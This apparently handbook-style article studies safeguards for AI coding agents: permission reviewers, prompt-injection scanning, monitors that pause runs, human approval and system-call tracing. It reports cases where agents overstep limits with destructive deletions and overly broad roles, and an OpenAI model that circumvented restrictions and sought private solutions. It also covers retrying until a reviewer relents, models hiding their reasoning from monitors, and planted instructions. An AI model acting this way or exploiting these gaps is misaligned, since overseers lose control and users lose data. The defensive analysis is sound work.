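According to the documentation, the first check arrived in version 2.1.178, although Anthropic's March description already included it. Teams on older versions should assume they don't have it. Since version 2.1.222, the reviewer also checks messages that one agent sends to another.

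### What the reviewer should receive

The designers of a reviewer have to decide how much of the agent's conversation to give it. Anthropic's reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's text to keep the agent from persuading the reviewer. An agent trying to finish its task might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, or that the branches are definitely its own. A reviewer that read these claims could accept them, but without the agent's text it has to judge the action itself.

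Removing the tool results from the reviewer's input protects against prompt injection. Suppose a file contains instructions to send the contents of `.env` to some website "for validation", and the agent obeys. The reviewer never receives the file, so the planted text can't mislead it directly. It can judge the call without the file, because nothing the user asked for involves sending credentials to that website. A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent receives them and adds a warning to suspicious ones. An attack therefore has to get past the scanner, redirect the agent, and produce a call that looks like part of the user's task.

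Anthropic also tried adding the agent's text and the tool results, which made the reviewer worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and contains more of the agent's framing. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Without tool results, the reviewer can't always tell whether the agent looked something up or made it up. For example, the agent might cancel "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that name. For the same reason, auto mode now blocks commands like `rm -rf "$VAR"` when the variable's value came only from earlier output, because the reviewer can't determine what the command would delete. The agent can try again with the full path written out.

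This design also makes the user's messages very powerful. In a test described in *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call it was shown when the instruction to make that call was in the user's message. That is mostly what it should do, but some programs paste customer emails or support tickets into the user's message, and an instruction planted in one of those would carry the user's authority. Developers should pass such text to the agent as a tool result instead.

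Since March, Anthropic has included the contents of `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for a project, in the reviewer's input. A team can write "never force push" there to guide both the agent and the reviewer. The file is often in the project's repository, so anyone who can edit it can also add text that the reviewer reads. Auto mode avoids this risk in the project's own settings files by ignoring any reviewer rules in them.

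The reviewer should also enforce limits that the user sets in conversation. If the user says "don't push", it should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. However, in long sessions the program replaces older messages with a summary (compaction), and the user's instruction may be lost. For a lasting restriction, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary code enforces.

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks. This reviewer can find out who owns job abc123, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written to influence it.

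### Related approval mistaken for consent

Auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or forced overwrite, but wrongly accepted something the user had said as consent for it.

In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project). Tidying a PR can involve a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, but the user hadn't mentioned that. In other cases, the reviewer treated a user's earlier approval of one action as approval for similar ones. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change made the reviewer worse overall.

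Some of these errors may be impossible to fix by improving the reviewer, because it doesn't have the information it needs. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The 128 tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up files and branches. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit.

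The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the 143 actions marked as prohibited in the answer key. But 132 of those actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output. A careful person could not have known from the conversation that these actions were prohibited, but would probably have asked the user.

Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, naming the environment, the owner and usually the project that the agent was allowed to touch. They gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again:

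| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual because a stricter reviewer normally blocks more harmless actions too. The statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Statements written by a user would probably help less.

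Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope statements included, none proposed a forbidden action. Claude Code reached the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. A team whose agents often delete the wrong things should start by writing down what those agents may touch.

A stronger reviewer model didn't solve the problem. For Codex and Qwen Code, misses stayed about the same or rose slightly. For Claude Code they fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code blocks a call when it gets no verdict. Wrong blocks on 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. Anyone who changes the reviewer's model should check whether refusals explain a lower miss rate.

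Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of tool outputs by running one common reviewing procedure with nine models. Adding tool outputs didn't help under the original requests, where the miss rate went from 58% to 62%. With the scope stated, adding them cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The reduction was largest for cancelled jobs, from 60% to 4%, where the command contains only a number and the owner's name appears in an earlier result.

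Ownership information is useful only if the reviewer has a rule about ownership. A design that keeps tool results from the reviewer could supply this information another way. For example, Claude Code lets a developer's hook attach a note for the reviewer to a tool result, and the note could name the job's owner as recorded by the cluster.

Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A company that wants its limits enforced should tell the reviewer that low risk doesn't make up for missing permission.

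### Commands whose effects the transcript doesn't contain

Sometimes neither the request nor the tool calls reveal what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which runs instructions stored in the project's own `Makefile`. The same command deletes temporary build files in one project but deletes the source code and its entire history in another.

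Wu and colleagues built pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where one version of the tool was harmless and the other destroyed a file. When a reviewer model was given only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the reviewer blocked a command in 52.0% of the harmless tasks. Giving it the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6% but raised wrong blocks to 61.8%. The extra context made the reviewer block more often without making it better at telling the two versions apart.

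Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container with the network off. It then gives the reviewer a short report of which files changed, which credentials the command read and which connections it attempted. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. When the reviewer had this report and the full conversation, harm fell to 7.8% and wrong blocks fell to 1.0%. The median review took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

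Caper suits commands that act on local files. It would help less with commands that delete remote branches, because the deletion happens on another server. With the network off, its report would contain only a failed attempt to connect.

### Changes to auto mode since March

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, after a study in which human approvers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Auto mode is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

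Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several changes to what the reviewer checks:

- **Hard denies.** The reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
- **Destinations.** Before a push or a pull request, the reviewer learns whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The same push can be routine in a private repository and a leak in a public one.
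- **Unsaved work.** Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard changes, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and tells the reviewer whether there is any unsaved work to lose.

The last two changes give the reviewer some of the facts it lost when Anthropic removed tool results. Claude Code collects these facts itself, so the reviewer doesn't have to read arbitrary text from web pages or files. After the changes, the reviewer's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks created by the testing company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

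The reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Since version 2.1.208, it usually gives each action a severity score instead of writing an explanation, so the agent receives only "Blocked by classifier". Logs therefore contain less about why a call failed, and teams that need the reasons may have to reconstruct them from the prompt and the rules.

### Acceptable steps, unacceptable outcome

Auto mode's reviewer receives earlier tool calls but decides about one call at a time. This can fail when an agent works for hours. Suppose an agent reads a customer list, writes a summary of it into the project's documentation, and later publishes the documentation. Each step seems acceptable on its own, since reading the list was part of the task, editing documentation is routine, and the user asked for the site to go live, but together they publish customer data.

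An agent can also get past a reviewer of single calls by trying repeatedly. If each attempt at an overeager action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed at least once in three attempts 43% of the time, and in ten attempts 84% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower, but the added risk from retries is one reason to stop an agent after repeated denials.

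OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. One user told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model was working on a public contest whose instructions asked people to submit results on GitHub, and it submitted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

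In another case, the model found that other systems had private solutions to the problem it was working on and tried to obtain them. In both cases, the model kept trying until it got past a restriction. Earlier models had usually stopped when blocked and returned to the user.

The two cases need different checks. A reviewer given the instruction "only to Slack" could have blocked the GitHub submission by checking that one call, provided the call passed through the reviewer. The second case is harder because each step could look acceptable alone. OpenAI concludes that a monitor also has to assess what outcome a sequence of actions is leading towards.

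### A monitor that can pause the run

OpenAI stopped internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting round a restriction set by the user or by the company's safety rules. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue.

Such a monitor costs more if it reads the run more often, but it can catch misbehavior sooner. The 50-turn run from the section on logging ends at 110,000 tokens. A monitor that reread everything after each turn would process about 3 million tokens. Rereading after every tenth turn would reduce that to 350,000, but the agent could make up to ten calls before the next check. The provider's cache would make both cheaper. A team could also review each risky call quickly and read the full run at intervals.

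To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited:

- OpenAI gives no numbers for the situations, the catches or the misses.
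- The model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour, because its output is partly random and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every environment exactly.
- The situations came from the incidents that had prompted the new safeguards, so they say little about new kinds of failure.
- There is no false positive rate. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

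Some of the misses also sound worse than "low severity" suggests. In one, the model connected to its user's other machines, and tried to connect to other employees' machines, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. It makes sense to judge severity by the damage done when deciding how urgently to respond, but a monitor's score should also count attempts that failed by luck.

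Besides changing the monitoring, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better in long runs, a weakness it had found in its models. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

### Reading the agent's reasoning afterwards

In March 2026, before these incidents, OpenAI described the system that produced the alert figures in the first section, which monitored its internal coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking, its strongest model at the time, read each conversation after the fact, and people looked at the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Unlike the July monitor, this system couldn't interrupt a run.

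The March system also read the agent's reasoning, the text a model writes to itself before it acts. This can be the clearest evidence available. When the long-running model got past a security check in the second case above, it wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the individual commands might have found nothing unusual.

Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from its auto mode reviewer because it might persuade the reviewer, while OpenAI lets its monitor read the reasoning because it might reveal misbehavior. Both choices make sense for their purpose. Auto mode's reviewer can approve actions, so an agent gains something by convincing it. A monitor that searches finished runs for problems benefits from any admission it finds. Anthropic describes the two methods as complementary because checking actions can catch a model that hides its reasons, and reading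 reasoning can catch one whose actions look harmless.

If a company uses its best model to monitor copies of itself, a model with bad intentions might not report itself. OpenAI has responded by running several monitors, including older models, on each conversation.

Reasoning has also become less reliable evidence since March. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it announced that it had secured its internal use of such models by monitoring all full trajectories, including their reasoning. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledges Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning than earlier models had, and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. A monitor for such a model shouldn't treat innocent-looking reasoning as a sign that the actions are safe.

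## Choosing the response: block, pause, ask a person or stop

When a rule or a reviewer model flags a call, the response can range from logging it to cutting off the agent's access. The choice depends on how much harm the call could do and how often such flags are wrong, because even a mild response wastes some work when the call was harmless.

### Seven responses in order of severity

| Response | Harm it prevents | Cost of a false alarm | What it can leave half-done |
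|---|---|---|---|
| Record the call | None directly, but the log helps with repairs | Time spent reading the entry | Nothing |
| Warn the agent | Harm from an agent that heeds the warning | The agent may distrust a good source or repeat work | Usually nothing |
| Refuse the call and let work continue | The effect of that call | A retry, or a task the agent can't finish | Earlier steps that relied on the refused one |
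| Hold the call for approval | The effect of the call, if the person says no | The agent waits and somebody has to read the request | The same, and conditions may change during the wait |
| Pause the session | Further calls by that agent | All its work stops until somebody looks | A change with several steps, while programs it started keep running |
| End the process | Further calls, and work by programs that end with it | The run, and any unsaved work | Partly written files, and jobs still running on other machines |
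| Withdraw credentials | Further use of that access by any program, anywhere | Every program that shares the credential fails | The same, plus any clean-up that needed the access |

A warning works only if the agent heeds it. Auto mode adds warnings to suspicious tool results and subagent reports. These may help an agent that hasn't yet acted on a planted instruction, but they won't stop one that is already following the attacker.

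Even refusing one call can do damage. Suppose an agent renames a database column and then has to update the program that reads it. If the monitor allows the first call and refuses the second, the program breaks. It is safer to review such steps together before the first one runs.

The last three responses differ in how much of an agent's activity they stop. Pausing an agent stops its next call, but a script it has already started keeps running. Ending the process usually ends that script too, but not a job the agent has submitted to a cluster. Withdrawing the credential can stop the job from using other services if they check the credential at each request. Some tokens stay valid until they expire, even after withdrawal, so an agent's tokens should be short-lived. Each agent should also have its own tokens, so that one false alarm doesn't cut off several agents. If an attacker may have copied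 a token, the team should withdraw it before ending the process, because the copy can still work after the agent has stopped.

Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, demonstrate two of these responses in CUGA, an agent from IBM. When a user asks it to "delete every contact in CRM", a check on the request ends the run before the agent starts work. In a second scenario, an attacker rewords a harmful request, gets past that check, and the agent writes code to drop a database. Another check scans the code for sensitive tools and pauses the run until a person confirms. The pause is the more dependable of the two here, since an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways but the code still has to call the tool. (This was a demonstration, and the paper doesn't measure how often either check fails.)

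### Most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor reviews 100,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. Give it auto mode's published error rates, a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17%:

| | Dangerous calls | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 | 99,990 × 0.004 ≈ 400 |
| Allowed | 1.7 | 99,590 |

The monitor catches about 8 dangerous calls, misses about 2 and blocks 400 harmless ones, so only about one in 50 of its blocks is correct.

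This follows from how rare dangerous calls are. If *p* is the share of calls that are dangerous, *m* the false negative rate and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of blocks that are right is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

If dangerous calls were ten times as common, about one block in six would be correct. For half the blocks to be correct at the original rate of 10 dangerous calls in 100,000, the monitor could block only one harmless call in 12,000. That rate is an assumption, and a team should replace it with an estimate from its own logs.

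Suppose the monitor ended the run at every alarm instead of refusing the call. It would end about 48 harmless runs for each bad one. Refusing the call already prevents the flagged action, so if each lost run wastes two hours of work, ending a bad run would have to prevent further harm worth 96 hours, on average, to break even. Refusing a harmless call only forces a retry. An alarm that is nearly always right, such as one for a known stolen token, can justify a much harsher response.

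By the same arithmetic, a false positive rate of 0.4% would put a false alarm in about 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 reviewed calls. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. Because false alarms alone could produce that rate, somebody would have to check whether the denials were right.

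### Refuse and continue

Auto mode is built around the cheap response. Along with each refusal, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic gives three examples from its own use:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software in a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.
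- An agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data reached for a role with full control of the cloud account.

Evidence suggests that agents often recover after an action is denied. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Their snapshot of 10,000 actions included seven denials, after which the agent took a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

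A refusal is more useful if it includes a reason. In one test of Caper, the system that runs a command in isolation before judging it, a user asked for a database migration, but the project's script also dropped three tables. Caper blocked the command because the database had shrunk and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration. Auto mode's refusals usually give only the name of the matching rule, such as "[Data Exfiltration]".

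An agent that can keep retrying might eventually get something past the reviewer, so auto mode pauses after the reviewer refuses 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user to approve each action, and auto mode resumes once the user approves one.

Three blocks in a row can come from a single mistake, because an agent often retries the same harmless action and the classifier blocks it again. If false alarms were independent, a run of three would be strong evidence of a real problem, since at a false positive rate of 0.4% it would occur by chance about once in 16 million tries. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. Pausing to ask a person therefore makes sense after three blocks in a row, but withdrawing credentials usually doesn't. The limit of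 20 total blocks mostly affects long sessions. At the same false positive rate, an agent would reach it through false alarms alone after about 5,000 reviewed calls.

OpenAI's Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews in the same turn, so older false alarms stop counting during a long turn. But an agent that made one forbidden attempt in every six reviewed actions would never trigger this rule, whereas auto mode would pause at the twentieth denial.

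Unattended runs need special care because there is nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic said these runs end when they reach a limit on denials. In the current version, a run that reaches a limit doesn't carry out the action, but the agent keeps working, and users can't change the limits. A team that wants an overnight run to stop after repeated denials has to count them itself and end the process.

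### How well people review permission prompts

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran.

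The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could refuse it, they would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly answer the same kind of question stop reading it. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed most of the dangerous commands, since they missed more than four in five even early in a session.

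The 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate for developers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have assumed the prompts were safe. The study also gives no false positive rate on its prompts for either the testers or auto mode. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that auto mode would probably still do better in a fairer test of routine prompts, but it is unclear by how much.

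Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because if only 10 calls in 100,000 were dangerous, an attentive user who refused only those would approve 99.99%. The 39% rejection rate for plans, the written proposals that the agent can present before it starts, is more informative. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, but they suggest that people do push back when they can understand what the agent is proposing.

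A third comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. It proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language, and 7 of them went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. There were three groups:

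- People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven.
- People who decided only on the ten actions that a model had picked out, which included all seven, blocked 53.9%.
- People who first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action blocked about 40%.

The third group did worst mainly because its members chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Standing rules help only if people are willing to choose "never". Even in the first group, 12 of 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

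The two experiments are too unlike each other to show why their results differ so much. Yan's participants answered at most 18 plainly worded questions, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers looked at commands, only one of which was dangerous. Filtering the prompts doesn't seem to be enough alone, since Yan's second group answered fewer questions than the first but didn't block more.

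### What fatigue does to other safeguards

Developers describe the same habits in surveys. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

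*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

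Too many permission prompts also lead people to switch the checks off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them. Each false alarm therefore wastes the user's time and gives them another reason to disable the monitor.

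### When a person should decide

Holding a blocked call for a person's approval can be weaker than refusing it, although it looks more cautious. In the example with 100,000 calls, sending every block to a person would mean 408 requests, only eight of them for dangerous calls. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about three and a half hours. A person who caught only 13.6% of dangerous calls would approve seven of the eight that the monitor had stopped. Even at the 59.6% in Yan's first group, three would get through.

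Human review makes more sense for changes that are rare and serious. The reviewer may know things that aren't in any log, such as that a colleague is about to demonstrate the system to a customer. A ten-minute delay matters little compared with losing a production database. Someone who gets two requests a week also has less reason to approve them without reading them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

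Experienced users seem to divide their work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. An engineer at the vehicle company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but reads every code review before it goes to a colleague. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are customer stories on Anthropic's site and include no measure of what the manual checks caught. They fit the survey of 203 developers, in which 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

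*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting calls by whether the action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Firm rules first block the most dangerous actions, other rules approve the low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. If people still receive dozens of requests a day, it is better to adjust what the agent can reach. OpenAI similarly recommends giving Codex a suitable folder to write in, or a narrow rule for a common command, when too many ordinary actions need review.

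### What an approval request should contain

Most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Such a prompt can be almost useless for a command like `python3 setup.py`, whose effects depend on the script. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) less often approved destructive commands or access to sensitive files. This may only be because careful people read diffs, but a diff does give them specific changes to check.

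Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests make the consequences of an action clear and say whether anyone can reverse it. For the branch deletion, a request could look like this (the details are invented):

```text
Delete 2 branches from the shared repository?

old-login    last commit 3f9c2ab, Priya, 4 days ago    NOT MERGED
old-search   last commit 81d07e4, Maria, 7 months ago  merged

You asked:   "clean up old branches"
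Stopped by:  you did not name these branches or the remote
To undo:     recreate each branch from its last commit, while
             the server still has that commit

[Delete old-search only]  [Delete both]
[Delete neither]          [Leave the remote alone from now on]
```

Maria can notice in a few seconds that Priya is still working on `old-login`. She would have learned only the branch names from the command alone. The last two buttons follow another recommendation from Salerno and colleagues, to let people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach.

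The monitor should itself look up the facts in the request, because a summary by the agent could repeat the agent's guesses or an attacker's claims. It should also recheck the last commits just before the command runs, in case Priya has added work while the request was waiting.

An approval should cover only what the person read. In Codex, a user who overrides a denial approves that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer still checks the retry. Auto mode also applies an approval to a single action unless the user says otherwise.

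### Before or after the call

A review after the call adds no delay, but it helps only if somebody can still undo the damage. Wu and colleagues compared two systems, Caper and YoloFS. Caper keeps a command's result only if the reviewer approves. YoloFS lets the agent run the command and then gives it a summary of the changed files so that it can undo the changes.

In 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool destroyed a file, 35.3% ended in harm with YoloFS and 7.8% with Caper. The agent never undid any changes in 36 of the 102 YoloFS runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. Reviewing first also let the agent finish more tasks safely, 60.8% with Caper compared with 22.5% with YoloFS, because Caper rolled back only the offending command and gave the reason. Part of the difference may come from the agent programs, since YoloFS ran inside Claude Code and Caper mostly didn't. But Caper also kept harm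 to 6.9% when it ran as a Claude Code hook.

Caper's isolation adds about half a second to each command it allows and 1.5 seconds to each one it blocks, on top of the time the reviewer takes. A rollback cannot retrieve a password that has already left the machine, so it is reasonable to review outgoing messages, remote deletions and payments before they happen, and edits to files under version control afterwards.

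### When the monitor doesn't answer

Every check that runs before a call will sometimes crash or take too long, so the designers have to decide whether the monitor then lets the call proceed ("fails open") or blocks it ("fails closed").

Failing open is risky because an agent, or an attacker who controls it, may be able to make the monitor fail, as with the huge integers in Shaw's tests. Random outages would add little risk. If the monitor were down for 0.1% of the 100,000 calls, the 100 unreviewed calls would include an average of 0.01 dangerous ones, compared with the 1.7 that the monitor misses when it is working.

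The defaults vary even within one product. Ordinary Claude Code hooks fail open by default on most systems, but a hook written as a callback in Anthropic's software development kit blocks the call if it times out. Auto mode fails closed when its classifier returns no verdict. If a hook's script starts the real check in the background and exits, Claude Code soon stops reading the output, and a later "deny" has no effect.

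For most agents, it makes sense to refuse shell commands, writes and outgoing requests during an outage, and to allow local reads but record them for later review. A request for human approval should also count as refused if it expires, since otherwise an action could go ahead just because nobody was available to review it.

Both the message to the agent and the log entry should distinguish an outage from a denial. Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe, so the agent has no reason to abandon a good approach. If a monitor counted timeouts as denials, a short outage could push every running agent over its denial limit at once and look like an attack.

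### The branch deletion, step by step

For Maria's request to "clean up old branches", the responses could escalate like this:

1. **The agent lists the remote branches.** The monitor records the call and its result, including each branch's last commit.
2. **The agent proposes to delete `old-login` and `old-search` from the remote.** The monitor refuses, and gives as the reason that Maria named neither the remote nor these branches. The agent can still tidy her local branches, then ask her about the others.
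3. **Maria answers.** If she writes "yes, delete old-search from the remote", the monitor allows that deletion and no other. If she writes only "go ahead", it sends her the request with the authors and dates.
4. **The agent tries `git push origin :old-login` instead of asking.** This is the same deletion in a different form, so the monitor refuses again. After a third refusal in a row, it pauses the session.
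5. **The agent searches configuration files for another token.** The monitor pauses the session at once. If the agent has already used a token it found, the team withdraws that token and checks what else it gave access to.

If the monitor is down at step 2, the deletion waits until the monitor is back up. If the team discovers the deletion only afterwards, ending the process won't bring the branches back, but somebody can recreate them from the commits recorded at step 1. If Maria had wanted both remote branches gone, she would only have had to send one short message after the refusal.

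## What the API boundary does not show

So far, the command that deleted the branches has always named them, so the monitor had something to check. Suppose instead that Maria's project already contains a script called `cleanup.sh`, and the agent runs it. The tool-call log and the operating system's own record might then contain the following (the details are invented):

```text
Tool-call log
  bash     ./scripts/cleanup.sh                             exit 0

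Operating system's record
  start    sh ./scripts/cleanup.sh
  open     /home/maria/project/.git/config
  start    git push origin --delete old-login old-search
  connect  git.example.com:443
```

When an agent runs a script, a monitor at the API boundary receives only the tool call that starts it. The monitor could look up the script's text, but the script can start other programs, and a reviewer can't easily read a compiled program.

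### One call, many effects

Prempti, the experimental tool that checks a coding agent's calls through hooks, intercepts tool calls, according to CNCF, "as declared by the agent, not the system calls those tool calls produce". A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file, start a process or connect to another computer. If an agent writes a program in C, compiles it and runs it, Prempti receives `gcc main.c -o main` and then `./main`, neither of which shows what the program does.

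A tool call can do more than the agent's trajectory records, and the difference is often harmless. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was checking a bibliography for fabricated entries. It ran a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The trajectory contains one action, but the operating system recorded 35 connections. In another example, the agent ran a script that came with a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts that developers add to an agent. The trajectory again contains one successful call, but the system calls show that the script also opened the user's private SSH key and connected to an unknown host.

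Tool results don't always show the effects of a security vulnerability. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) traced 51 security effects of vulnerabilities in open-source software that agents run on. In 32 cases, the effect was identifiable in the text that the model received. In 15, the tool returned some sign of the effect, but the agent program dropped it before building the next prompt. In the other 4, the tool result contained no trace of the effect. A log of prompts would therefore have missed 19 effects, while a log of raw tool results would have missed 4. This is a good reason to record each tool's output before the agent program shortens or reformats it.

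A list of the agent's tools can also give the wrong idea of what the agent can do. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) sorted the possible effects of one agent's tools into ten classes and found that the shell alone could produce effects in five of them.

### Recording both sides with AgentSight

One remedy is to monitor the operating system as well as the API. A record of system calls alone lacks the user's request and the model's response, so `git push origin --delete` looks the same whether or not Maria asked for it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025) describes a system that records system calls along with requests and responses, and links them.

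AgentSight uses eBPF, a feature of Linux that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks each program for safety before loading it and then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs. This needs no change to the agent's code. AgentSight works in four steps:

1. **Copy the model traffic.** Before an agent sends a prompt over an encrypted connection, it passes the readable text to a function in an encryption library. AgentSight attaches a probe to that function and copies the text. A second probe copies the model's response after decryption. Unlike a decrypting web proxy, this needs no extra certificates.
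2. **Record the system calls.** Other probes record when a program starts, opens a file or connects to a host. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and the processes descended from it, since a busy machine produces far too many events to store.
3. **Link the two records.** AgentSight uses three clues, described below, to match each system event with the model response that led to it.
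4. **Ask a second model.** A language model reads the linked record, explains anything suspicious and gives a confidence score. It works in the background, so the agent doesn't wait for it.

The clues in step 3 are ancestry, timing and matching arguments. If the agent started a shell and the shell started Git, the chain of parent processes connects Git to the agent. If Git started within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, that response probably caused it. This is more likely if `old-login` appears in both the response and Git's arguments.

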